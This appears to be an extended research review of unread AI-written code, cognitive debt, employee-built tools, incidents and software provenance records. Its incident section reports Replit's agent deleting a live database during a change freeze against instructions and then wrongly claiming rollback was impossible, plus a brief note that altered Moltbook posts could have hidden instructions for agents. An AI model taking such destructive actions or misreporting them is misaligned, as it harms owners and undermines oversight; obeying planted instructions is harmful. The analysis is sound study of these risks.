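Newman and colleagues' survey gives only mixed support for the idea that reviewers now know less about the code. While 43% of respondents said review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger share, 62%, said reviewing felt less like mentoring, and only 19% disagreed.

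AI review hasn't clearly helped people keep up with the volume of code. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most to review are the first to look for help. Of those asked, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

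Interviewees described authors who passed review comments to an agent and came back with changes that didn't address them. In the survey, 24% said that authors' changes now failed to address their comments more often, but 31% said this happened less often. The interviewees may have had worse experiences than most because they did more reviews and some worked with old code that agents handle badly, so their interviews are more useful for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

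### Giving the bug back to the agent

Some developers have stopped trying to understand the code at all. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. All of them build agents for software work, and 18 of the interviewees also use such agents every day.

One interviewee had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines, or nearly 800 every working day. Another said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" on reading them.

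A developer whom the researchers call P13 said that people can't understand such code when it breaks, so P13 asks an AI to analyse and fix the bug. P13 then runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Lyu and colleagues point out that this avoids the gap in understanding without closing it. Even after the repair, no person knows why the program failed. The tests also protect only the behaviour they cover, so a repair could remove something like the payment safeguard without anyone noticing.

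Even people who build agents aren't enthusiastic about this approach. Of the survey respondents, 54% rated it effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices, while 84% rated writing down recurring project knowledge for agents effective. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the group is mixed.

P13's method may be sensible for a disposable tool. If the logistics manager's dashboard stops loading, an agent can fix it, and the manager can see that it loads again. But the method depends on somebody noticing a bug. Nobody has reported the 5% figure as wrong, so there is no bug report to give the agent.

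One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees, P8, defended not reading code by comparing agents to compilers. Programmers once distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code that compilers produced, but most people eventually stopped writing machine code. P8 expects the same to happen with AI. This is probably the best argument for not reading code, because it explains how people could know less about one layer of a system and still control the system.

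The comparison between agents and compilers works less well when the request is vague. The manager who asks an agent for "late orders" leaves it to choose which delivery date to use, whereas a programmer makes that choice before giving a compiler the query. Compilers also follow fixed rules, but another interviewee, P17, could run the same agent twice on the same task and get different scores. The analogy would be stronger for a team that states its requirements precisely and tests them well, but the team would then have to understand those requirements and tests.

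Reading the code also isn't enough if the program relies on a language model. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had seen their agents get better or worse after a provider updated the underlying model, although they had changed nothing themselves. If the dashboard used a model to sort customers' complaints by cause, someone who had read every line of its code in March could still be unable to explain why the categories looked different in April.

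### The students who couldn't change their own product

P13 at least knew that nobody understood the code. A team can be worse off if its members assume that one of them understands it. This seems to have happened to Storey's entrepreneurship students, who by about week eight could no longer make simple changes safely.

Storey had encouraged the students to use AI to move faster, and at first it worked. They got products to users and received feedback, but then struggled to act on it. In an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), Storey said that on one team, a single student had supervised the AI that wrote the code and so was supposed to be the one who knew it. When somebody requested a change, the student admitted being unable to make it because every attempt broke something else.

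The students had also lost track of which features they were building, why, and who on the team knew what. Knowing who knows what matters in any organisation, because people can work with software they don't understand as long as they know whom to ask. If purchasing wants to know where the 5% comes from, it will ask the logistics manager, whose name is on the dashboard. Until someone asks, both departments can believe the company understands the figure.

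The story is one teacher's recollection of a student project. There was no similar team working without AI to compare against, and student projects also got into trouble before coding agents existed. The story illustrates how a team can lose shared knowledge, but it doesn't show how often AI causes this or whether it happens to experienced teams.

This single case has also been widely repeated. Storey (2026) described it in a blog post on 9 February, Willison (2026) shared it six days later, and Storey's paper on the three kinds of debt repeated it in March. Someone who read all of these and the LeadDev article might think that several teams had reported the same problem.

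The repetition affects research too. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed what practitioners had published about losing their understanding of software. They found 135 candidate sources dating from February 2025 to September 2026 and kept 76 after checking their relevance and quality. Most were articles by individual practitioners, and 11 came from companies or vendors. March 2026, just after Storey's post, had the most sources, with 16.

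The researchers knew that many accounts were responses to the post and left out those that only reframed it. But the quotation they use to show that teams mistake cognitive debt for technical debt matches Storey's description of the students word for word, and Storey also co-wrote the review. The 76 sources therefore amount to fewer than 76 independent observations, though the overlap doesn't make the review wrong.

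The review is more useful as a collection of observations. Several writers say the loss goes unnoticed until someone has to change the program or deal with an outage, because the code works and the tests pass. One writer says a ten-minute fix can then become a four-hour investigation. Another points out that a departing engineer leaves notes and can still answer questions, whereas knowledge from an AI coding session disappears when the session ends.

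Others dispute that AI is the real cause. One writer calls cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies. Tavantzis and colleagues don't count how many writers hold each view, because people who publish on the subject aren't typical developers. Their main search also required phrases such as "cognitive debt" or "loss of understanding", so it was unlikely to find developers who stopped reading code and had no trouble.

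These accounts differ on whether people know what they are missing. Lyu and colleagues describe developers who knowingly accept the risk, including one who compared AI-generated code to a landmine but felt unable to stop. Tavantzis and colleagues' sources more often describe a gap that nobody notices. Both probably happen, but a survey can measure only the gaps people are aware of, so it would miss cases like the logistics manager, who would not report any difficulty understanding the dashboard.

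A survey of former interns at the software company Infobip, which LeadDev also reports, hints at the same difficulty. Interns from before the company's AI era rated their technical growth at 2.50 points on average. Later interns rated theirs at 1.56, yet they were more satisfied with the programme. This suggests that people can be happy with work that teaches them less, but the comparison is weak because the interns rated their own skills and the earlier groups had more years of work in which to improve.

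### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say

The companies that make coding agents have detailed records of how their own staff use them. They publish figures on how much code AI writes and how often it succeeds, but these don't show how much of that code a person reads. Google says its engineers approve AI-generated code, but this doesn't show how much of it they read either.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. They may have differed on whether fully delegated work needs a light check or none at all. Interviewees said they checked closely when a task was complex or the stakes were high, but one said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

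By June 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff had corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged the sessions, and it counted one as successful only if the agent didn't need correcting. If a person overlooks a fault, no correction is recorded, so a falling correction rate could mean that the code is better, that people check it less, or both.

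The article also quotes unnamed employees. One had not written any code for about five months, though they may still have been reading it. Another described having "no idea what I've been up to anymore" on days when everything breaks. Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they show that some staff lose track of their work but not how many.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from January to July 2026, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI system classified the tasks, and the figure excludes those whose outcome was unclear. An intervention might mean reading the code and finding a mistake, or just telling the agent which experiment to run next.

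By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A researcher with an average share of those agents could not watch everything they did in real time, even by doing nothing else.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and its automated reviewer is a partial answer. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. According to a source in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, another review tool, CodeRabbit, caught about 82% of planted bugs. The tools and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but bugs that caused real incidents are a more demanding test than planted ones.

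In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) suggested that shared understanding may become the bottleneck instead, and an automated reviewer does nothing to relieve it.

Staff at these companies also seem to be asking each other for less help. An Anthropic engineer said that junior colleagues came with questions less often. Another employee missed the small favours that used to create "a little mutual awareness". At OpenAI, posts fell in one of the main technical support channels. Attendance declined at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI treats this as the removal of a bottleneck, which it probably is. But staff also learned from these questions what their colleagues were working on and where they were stuck, which is the kind of knowledge Storey's students lacked.

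Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so they benefit when people believe that agents succeed with little supervision. Their remarks about overloaded reviewers and confused staff deserve somewhat more weight, because such remarks don't help sell the agents. Companies that sell tools for reviewing or controlling AI-written software have the opposite interest, because worried managers buy those tools. A survey from such a company is weak evidence that unread code is a widespread problem, unless the company publishes its questions and explains how it chose the respondents.

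### Tools that nobody would have built by hand

Anthropic's 2025 study comes closest to measuring how much new software exists only because AI made it easy to produce. Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, such as interactive data dashboards, small tools that speed up another task, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this would be about 16% of all their work.

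The 27% estimate is rough. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose one of five ranges, starting with 0–20% and 20–40%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, the true average of people's estimates could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. People also had to guess what they and their colleagues would have done without Claude. The figure includes documentation, tests and larger projects, so small tools make up only part of it.

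The survey predates the most capable agents, but Anthropic's June 2026 article still gives exploratory tools as an example of extra work, along with long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years. The article doesn't say how many of the fixes a person read.

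Extra software is especially likely to go unread because reviewing it can take much of the time it saves. Suppose a small tool would save its user two hours in total. Nobody would build it by hand if that took a day, but it is clearly worth having if an agent can build it with ten minutes of the user's attention. An hour of a colleague's time to review the code would use up more than half of the remaining benefit, so the user has a good reason to skip the review.

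Some writers in Tavantzis and colleagues' review accept this reasoning for prototypes, arguing that people don't need to understand short-lived code as thoroughly as software they must maintain. That is reasonable if the code is short-lived and its mistakes do little harm, which is no longer true of the manager's dashboard. None of these surveys covered whether the small tools people had made were still running, or who had started to rely on them.

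## Incidents with unapproved tools, from spreadsheets to AI-built apps

Companies often learn who relies on a small tool only when it fails. Incident reports therefore cover what happened after a particular tool went into use, which surveys and code histories miss. Most of the recent reports concern data that a tool left open to strangers or that an agent deleted. The older ones concern spreadsheets, which employees have built without programmers' help for decades.

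### Why employees build their own tools

Haralanova (2026), in *Your Next Major Security Vulnerability Wasn't Built by Hackers but Your Collegues*, attributes the rise of shadow IT, the unapproved software that staff use at work, to overloaded IT departments. The article draws on an interview with Antigoni Kourou, who managed digital projects at ING Bank for a decade and saw business units wait in long queues for official help. Many repetitive tasks were too small to justify an IT project, so people did them by hand. Kourou now runs a startup, NEKOD, and may benefit if companies take the problem seriously, but her explanation is plausible because a dashboard needed for a single meeting would not reach the front of such a queue in time.

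People who build these tools usually aren't hiding anything. An article by the security company Red Access in The Hacker News (2026) gives some typical examples. A marketing manager builds a campaign tracker and connects it to the system that holds the real sales figures. A finance team builds a dashboard to prepare for a board meeting and loads invoices into it before Friday.

Red Access argues that AI-built apps differ from older shadow IT. When a team subscribed to the planning service Trello without telling anyone, the company's data sat with an outside vendor, but the vendor at least had user accounts and a log of who did what. An AI-built app may have no login, a direct connection to the company's customer records, and a public web address. The comparison leaves out spreadsheets, which often had no login or log either and were easy for anyone to forward by email. But a spreadsheet normally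 held a copy of some data, and a stranger couldn't find it with a search engine.

The same article explains why a company's security software may miss these apps. A monitoring program on an employee's laptop detects only an ordinary browser. A filter that catches people pasting customer data into a chatbot doesn't detect data moving directly from one online service to another. Software that lists the online services in use may count every app on a building platform as one approved service. Red Access sells a product meant to fill these gaps, and the article reports no test of other companies' products. The point about lists is still easy to believe, because if the logistics company has approved the platform, its list will include the platform but not the late-orders dashboard.

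### What auditors found in spreadsheets

The best evidence on tools that employees build for themselves comes from spreadsheets. Raymond Panko collected audits of working spreadsheets in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, first published in 1998 and later updated. In those from the mid-1990s onwards, auditors found errors in roughly nine out of ten spreadsheets.

Panko's explanation is mostly that small error rates add up across many formulas. Even people who work carefully make a mistake in at least 1% of the formulas they write. If a spreadsheet has 200 formulas, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. About 87% of such spreadsheets would therefore contain at least one error.

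The audits were small. Some counted every wrong formula, while others counted only errors big enough to matter. So the "nine out of ten" figure doesn't measure how many spreadsheets led someone to a bad decision.

Panko also tested how well people find errors when they look for them. People who inspected a spreadsheet alone found about 60% of the errors planted in it, and groups of three found about 80%. The first figure is close to the 67% that participants in Oertel and colleagues' study found in code they had never seen. The tasks differed, but in both cases people who knew they were looking for errors, and had little else to do, missed about a third or more of them.

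### Two official accounts of spreadsheet failures

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that a new model for calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a set of investments could lose on a bad day, ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets. Staff copied and pasted data from one spreadsheet to the next.

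To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeller intended to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would have appeared as 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The task force thought this error probably lowered the estimate of risk.

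The bank's model review group approved this model in January 2012, knowing that it depended on manual work in spreadsheets, so the model was not shadow IT. The error didn't cause the loss, since the traders chose their positions, but it made those positions look safer when the bank was relying on the model's figure to keep risk within limits.

In 2020, Public Health England was loading positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories into the systems that produced the daily figures and supplied contact tracers. On 4 October, it announced that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures because some files had exceeded their maximum size. The BBC reported that the agency was using an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each test took up several rows, so one file had room for only about 1,400 cases, and the rest were left off.

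People who tested positive received their results on time, but the contact tracers did not get the missing cases until 3 October. By then, some of the infected people's contacts had gone days without a warning. Nobody had made a mistake in a formula, and the process had worked until there were too many cases. Someone could have checked every row against the laboratory's records in July and found nothing wrong.

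### Apps whose databases had no access rules

Employees can now use AI tools to build a whole web application as easily as they once built a spreadsheet. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI tool and using the result without reading the code. Many reported faults in vibe-coded apps involve the same missing safeguard.

These apps often keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The web page runs in the visitor's browser and requests data directly from the database, using a key that any visitor can find in the page's code. This is harmless if the database has row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. Without these rules, a visitor can rewrite the request that loads their own profile to ask for everybody's rows, and the database will return them.

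In normal use, an app looks the same with or without the rules. A manager who signs in and sees the right information doesn't learn what a stranger could see, and a test of the same situation would also pass.

In March 2025, Matt Palmer found this fault in Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites and was made with the app-building tool Lovable. One altered request returned the email addresses of about 500 users. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to visit the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, record each page's requests for data, and repeat those requests, changed to ask for all the data. The altered requests worked on 170 projects, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other paid services.

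This share can't be applied to all apps built with Lovable, because the showcase probably contained better work than average and the script checked only homepages, so it would have missed faults behind a login. But some of the tables may have held nothing private. Palmer also worked at Replit, a competitor, and had a reason to publicise Lovable's faults. However, an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same problem in April and showed publicly that it exposed people's home addresses and the size of their debts.

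Lovable responded that month with a security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. In late May, two months after the first report, Palmer examined Linkable again. It now had rules for people who were signed in, but someone could bypass them by removing the proof of login from a request. Palmer added a record marked as paid to the database without paying. A Lovable employee was maintaining the site at the time.

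The two sides disagree about whose job it was to prevent this. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of security flaws, marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Customers may have agreed to that, but Palmer suspected that many of them didn't understand the rules, and someone who has never heard of row-level security can't check it. Lovable's position therefore makes someone responsible for each app's data but doesn't make that person more likely to have checked whether it is protected.

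Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous within days in January 2026, had the same fault on a larger scale. Its founder publicly reported writing none of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found the database key within minutes. The database had no access rules, so anyone could use the key to read 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million tokens, which work as passwords for the agents' accounts. The database also held the email addresses of more than 17,000 agent owners and 29,631 addresses from a sign-up list for a planned product.

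The researchers could also change posts. This was potentially worse than reading them, because thousands of agents were using the posts as input, and an attacker could have hidden instructions in them.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 on 31 January, and the founder's team made a first repair 83 minutes later. That repair protected the most sensitive tables but left others readable and every post open to changes. The team needed three more repairs, each after the researchers had found or tested something else, and finished at 01:00. Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, had found the fault independently, so others could have as well. Wiz doesn't report that anyone stole the data.

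Some of the exposed conversations contained keys to OpenAI's services, which people had shared because they thought the messages were private. Deleting Moltbook would not have cancelled those keys, so the exposure would have outlasted the program. It also affected OpenAI, which had nothing to do with the fault.

Programmers left databases open long before AI wrote code, so AI authorship doesn't fully explain either case. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that it was "a very simple exposure" and that the company had found it in many other vibe-coded apps. AI probably contributed by letting people publish apps that stored strangers' data without learning how the storage worked. It probably also mattered that many people used the same tool, which can give all their apps the same fault. Two employees who each write a spreadsheet will usually make different mistakes, but the 170 projects in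 Lovable's showcase had much the same one.

### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data in a live database against the instructions of its user, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. He had spent nine days using the agent to build an app for that community without a developer. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which contained records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, during a freeze when it was not supposed to change anything.

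Lemkin knew about the app and used it daily, so this was not shadow IT. But Lemkin didn't know that the preview and live versions shared a single database, which meant any experiment on the preview could destroy real records. Because the fault lay in how the platform was set up, someone without a technical background might not have found it even by reading the app's code line by line. Asking where the test data was stored probably would have revealed the problem.

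The agent then said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible because every older version was gone. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the company's data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). An owner who believed the agent would not have tried to recover it.

The details come mainly from Lemkin, and accounts of them differ in places. SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze on changes. In The Register, the remark about the warnings follows a description of a different problem, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 invented people. The deletion itself isn't in doubt, since Replit's chief executive responded within 72 hours by announcing separate databases for testing and live use, with the agent restricted to the testing database by default.

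A professional engineer, Alexey Grigorev, made a similar mistake a few months later. He was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that a setup error on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish the real parts from duplicates to clean up. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon, which hosted it, and said safety checks were lost because he had let the agent both make and carry out the changes. He knew how to read the commands, so a lack of skill doesn't explain this case.

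AI played a more direct role in these two deletions than in the exposed databases, because an agent chose and ran the commands. But the agents could do this only because someone had given them access to live data. Withholding that access, or at least requiring a person to approve each deletion, would have helped more than reviewing the program.

### Scans of publicly reachable apps

Every AI-built tool in the cases so far had an owner who knew about it. Red Access searched for ones that companies might not know about and found more than 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 or Netlify.

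Accounts of the scan differ on how many assets contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) puts the number at about 5,000. In Red Access's own article in The Hacker News, about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget gives the same breakdown, with 40% of the 5,000 apps exposing such data. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it comes from the company that did the count. It is roughly one in 190 of the assets scanned.

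Axios opened several of the apps and confirmed that they were exposed. One showed a shipping company's expected arrivals at ports, another showed internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, and a third contained a British cabinet supplier's complete conversations with customers. Red Access also described a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Some of the apps Axios had seen were offline within days, after the companies heard about them.

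Lovable and Base44 said that Red Access had not given them the web addresses they needed to investigate. Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Replit's chief executive pointed out that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. These are fair objections to calling every public app a leak, and some of the 380,000 were surely meant to be public, but it is harder to believe that a business would deliberately publish its customers' conversations.

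On some of the platforms, apps were public by default, so employees who never opened the settings menu published company data without deciding to.

Red Access presents the apps as shadow IT, but a scan from outside can only show that a page is open and what is on it. Only the companies could say whether their IT departments had approved an app, had never heard of it, or had approved it on the understanding that it would be private. The published accounts contain few details about who built each app, how long it had been open, or whether a stranger had copied anything.

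### Amazon's outages

The most widely reported outages that the press linked to AI happened at Amazon, but they fit this report's subject least well. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). One had happened in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's own coding tool, Kiro, make changes.

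Amazon replied that the December disruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a person who had set up access permissions incorrectly, and said the same could have happened with any tool or none. It called the claim about a second AWS outage entirely false. But it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that one person, or a tool acting with one person's permissions, had been able to change live systems without a colleague's review.

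A month later, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports by the Financial Times and CNBC that an internal document prepared for a meeting on the problem originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that line before the meeting.

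Amazon said that AI tools played a part in only one of the recent incidents and that "none involved AI-written code". In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far.

Both accounts may be accurate. "AI-assisted changes" is a broader category than AI-written code, and would include changes an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice. The internal document also covered more months than Amazon's statement did. Amazon sells AI coding tools and has an interest in clearing them, but it has the incident records, while the journalists had seen only documents written before the investigation was complete or for another purpose.

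If Amazon is right, the incident happened because the engineer accepted an explanation without checking the outdated page it came from, not because someone failed to read a program. This is closer to a reviewer approving code without understanding it than to a manager keeping a secret dashboard.

Nolan quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that colleagues rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, and nothing links it to these outages.

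### Who knew about each tool

The table lists the main cases. In the last column, "exposed" means that strangers could read the data, whether or not anyone did.

| Case | Who built it | Who knew of it | What nobody had checked properly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's risk model | A modeller at the bank | The bank and its reviewers | One formula | Risk looked too low |
| England's test results | Public Health England | The agency | What happened when a file was full | 15,841 cases reported late |
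| Lovable's showcase | Project owners, with AI | The owners and Lovable | Database access rules | Data exposed in 170 projects |
| Moltbook | Its founder, with AI | The founder | Database access rules | 1.5 million tokens exposed |
| SaaStr's app | Its founder, with AI | The founder | Whether test and live data were separate | About 2,400 records deleted, then restored |
| Red Access's scan | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Who could open the app | Data exposed in over 2,000 apps |
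| Amazon's shopping site | Amazon | Amazon | Advice from an AI tool | Part of one outage |

Moltbook, SaaStr's app and probably most of the Lovable projects belong with the tools whose code nobody has read but whose owner is known. Having a known owner made them comparatively easy to repair. Wiz could message one person who could change Moltbook's database, and the exposure ended the same night. Linkable also had a known owner but was still exposed two months after Palmer's first report, so a known owner helps only if that person acts and understands the fault well enough to fix it.

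JPMorgan's model is the clearest example of approval without sufficient understanding. A competent group reviewed it, knew the process was fragile and approved it anyway. Lovable's automated security scan had the same effect, because it could pass an app whose rules didn't protect anything.

Only the Red Access scan offers evidence of tools that the people responsible may not have known about. It covers thousands of apps but does not give a full history of any of them. Detailed cases are lacking partly because a company that discovers an unapproved dashboard can switch it off and has no need to tell anyone, unless customers' data was exposed. Their absence is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens.

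### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are written about tools that failed. To judge how risky unapproved tools are, a company would also need to know how many never caused harm, and none of these sources gives that number. The scans come closest because they include apps without a visible fault, but they cover only publicly accessible apps.

Suppose a large company's staff have built 10,000 tools with AI, with 9,500 behind the company's login and 500 on the open web. If 200 of those 500 expose sensitive data, a scan from outside would find a leak rate of 40%, though those 200 are only 2% of everything the staff have built. Red Access's 40% is also a share of the apps that can be found from outside, so a manager can't apply it to all of a company's tools. The manager also can't assume that the other 9,500 are safe, because the scan didn't cover them.

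Incident reports also overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. A stranger can notice an open database and an owner will notice a missing one, but neither is likely to notice a plausible but misleading figure, such as the dashboard's 5%. Most AI-era cases here involve security or deleted data, perhaps only because those faults are the easiest to find. Auditors who examined the calculations in spreadsheets found unnoticed errors nearly everywhere.

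It is also unclear whether AI made these faults more common. Palmer's script found exposed data in 10.3% of one group of AI-built projects, but nobody ran it on a similar group of hand-written ones. In a sample of 470 pull requests that Nolan cites, CodeRabbit, which sells code review, found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written by AI as in those written by people. The sample came from open-source projects, where contributors submit their code for review, so the result may not apply to a manager's private tool. The agents have also improved a lot since the earliest of these cases, and Replit has changed the setup that made the deletion possible.

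A case report also can't prove that a review would have prevented the harm. After an incident, the fault looks obvious because everyone knows where it was. A review at Moltbook probably would have found the problem, since researchers who knew what to look for found it within minutes. But their first warning led to an incomplete repair, so a single review might have caught one gap and missed the others. At England's health agency, a reviewer would have had to think of testing a file with too many cases. JPMorgan's model passed its review despite its faults.

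CodeRabbit's David Loker described a near miss to Nolan in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the live database. Someone caught it, so there was no outage, and the incident is on record only because Loker mentioned it to a reporter.

Panko's auditors avoided much of this uncertainty by choosing spreadsheets first and then looking for errors, so they could also count those without errors. A company could similarly draw 100 AI-built tools at random from those still in use and have someone check each tool's figures, its access rules and what it can delete. But a random draw needs a list of the tools, and the list would leave out those that nobody responsible knows about.

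## What records of a program's origin can show after the fact

When a company finds a faulty tool, it has to work out how the fault got there. If nobody remembers, the company depends on the tool's provenance, a record of who or what made it, from which inputs, and how.

Suppose that under the logistics company's contract with its largest customer, an order is late if it arrives after the date first promised. The October report to management lists 5% of orders as late, a figure taken from the dashboard. The customer has counted 12% and wants compensation. An agent wrote the dashboard in January and regenerated it in April, July and October. An investigator has to find out where the 5% came from. Assume for now that the company kept every kind of record it could.

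### The signed build record

A build turns source code into a program that is ready to run. The main standard for recording builds is SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering on its way from the programmer to the user. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). SLSA recommends writing the record in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software.

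When the build platform finishes building a program, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The platform puts the hash in a statement about how it built the program and signs the statement with a secret key. Months later, an investigator can calculate the hash of the program on the server, find the statement with the same hash, and use the platform's public key to check that nobody has changed the statement.

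| Field | Contents | October dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Name and hash of the finished program | late-orders, 9f3c… |
| buildType | The kind of build, which explains how to read the inputs | Standard web application |
| externalParameters | Inputs that a user could set | Code repository and branch |
| internalParameters | Settings chosen by the platform (optional) | Size of the build machine |
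| resolvedDependencies | Files the build fetched, with their hashes | Commit 7b21…, a chart library |
| builder.id | The platform trusted to run the build and record it | The company's build server |
| metadata | Run number, start and finish times | Run 418, 2 October, 09:14 |
| byproducts | Other files worth keeping, such as logs | The build log |

With this record, the investigator can trace the running program to the exact commit it came from. The query in that commit uses the carrier's revised date, which explains the 5%. If the company also kept the older code, the investigator can use the earlier build records to find that the January and April versions used the revised date, the July version used the date first promised, and the October version used the revised date again. The definition of "late" therefore changed with the July version and again with the October version.

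The record can't show whether either change was right. SLSA explicitly leaves out code quality, and the agent chose the date before the build began. A valid signature can therefore accompany a misleading figure. SLSA version 1.2 adds a "Source Track", which covers how each revision of the source code was created and which controls applied at the time. That could show whether the company required a second person to approve the October commit.

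A company could also treat the agent's work as a kind of build, with the manager's request as one of the inputs. Build records are partly meant to let others rebuild a program, but an agent may write a different program each time, so the company would still need to save the code.

### Ingredients and labels

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. SLSA compares this list to the ingredient label on food, and compares its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

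The list mainly helps the investigator rule out causes. If the October version had a newer date-handling library than the July version, the library might treat time zones differently and assign orders delivered near midnight to another day. They could test that in an hour. But the list covers components taken from elsewhere, and the fault is in the few lines the agent wrote itself.

Labels on a commit help show who or what wrote its code. An agent may appear as the author or co-author, or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author, with the person who gave it the task as co-author. Since March 2026, its commits have also linked to the agent's session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

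The signature on these commits makes them appear as "Verified" on the website, according to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*. The label confirms only who signed the commit, though a hurried reader could think it means somebody checked the code.

Other labels contain more detail. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes separate lines for the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt and the AI's reasoning. With such a label, the investigator might not need a separate log. But developers have to add the lines themselves, and a manager who doesn't know what a commit message is won't do that.

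### From a line of code to a conversation

Programmers normally use the command "git blame" to find the last commit that changed a line. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the command doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change. It assesses a format that the company behind the Cursor code editor proposed to record that information.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a record that links ranges of lines in a code file to the conversation that produced them. The record can include the model's name, a web address for the conversation, and a hash of the lines so that a program can recognise them after they move. To find where the dashboard's date rule came from, the investigator would run git blame on the line to identify the commit, find the trace for that commit and file, and open the conversation linked to the matching range.

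The format is still a draft, version 0.1.0. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, put it in its "Assess" category in April 2026. A record can be valid with very little in it. The smallest example in the specification shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file at a certain time. It doesn't identify the model or link to a conversation. The specification lets implementers decide how to store the records.

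Git AI, a working tool that is now part of OpenAI, records similar information. After each edit by the agent, it compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. If a person edits the files between agent runs, it marks the lines they changed as human-written. When someone commits the code, the tool combines these marks into a log and attaches it to the commit.

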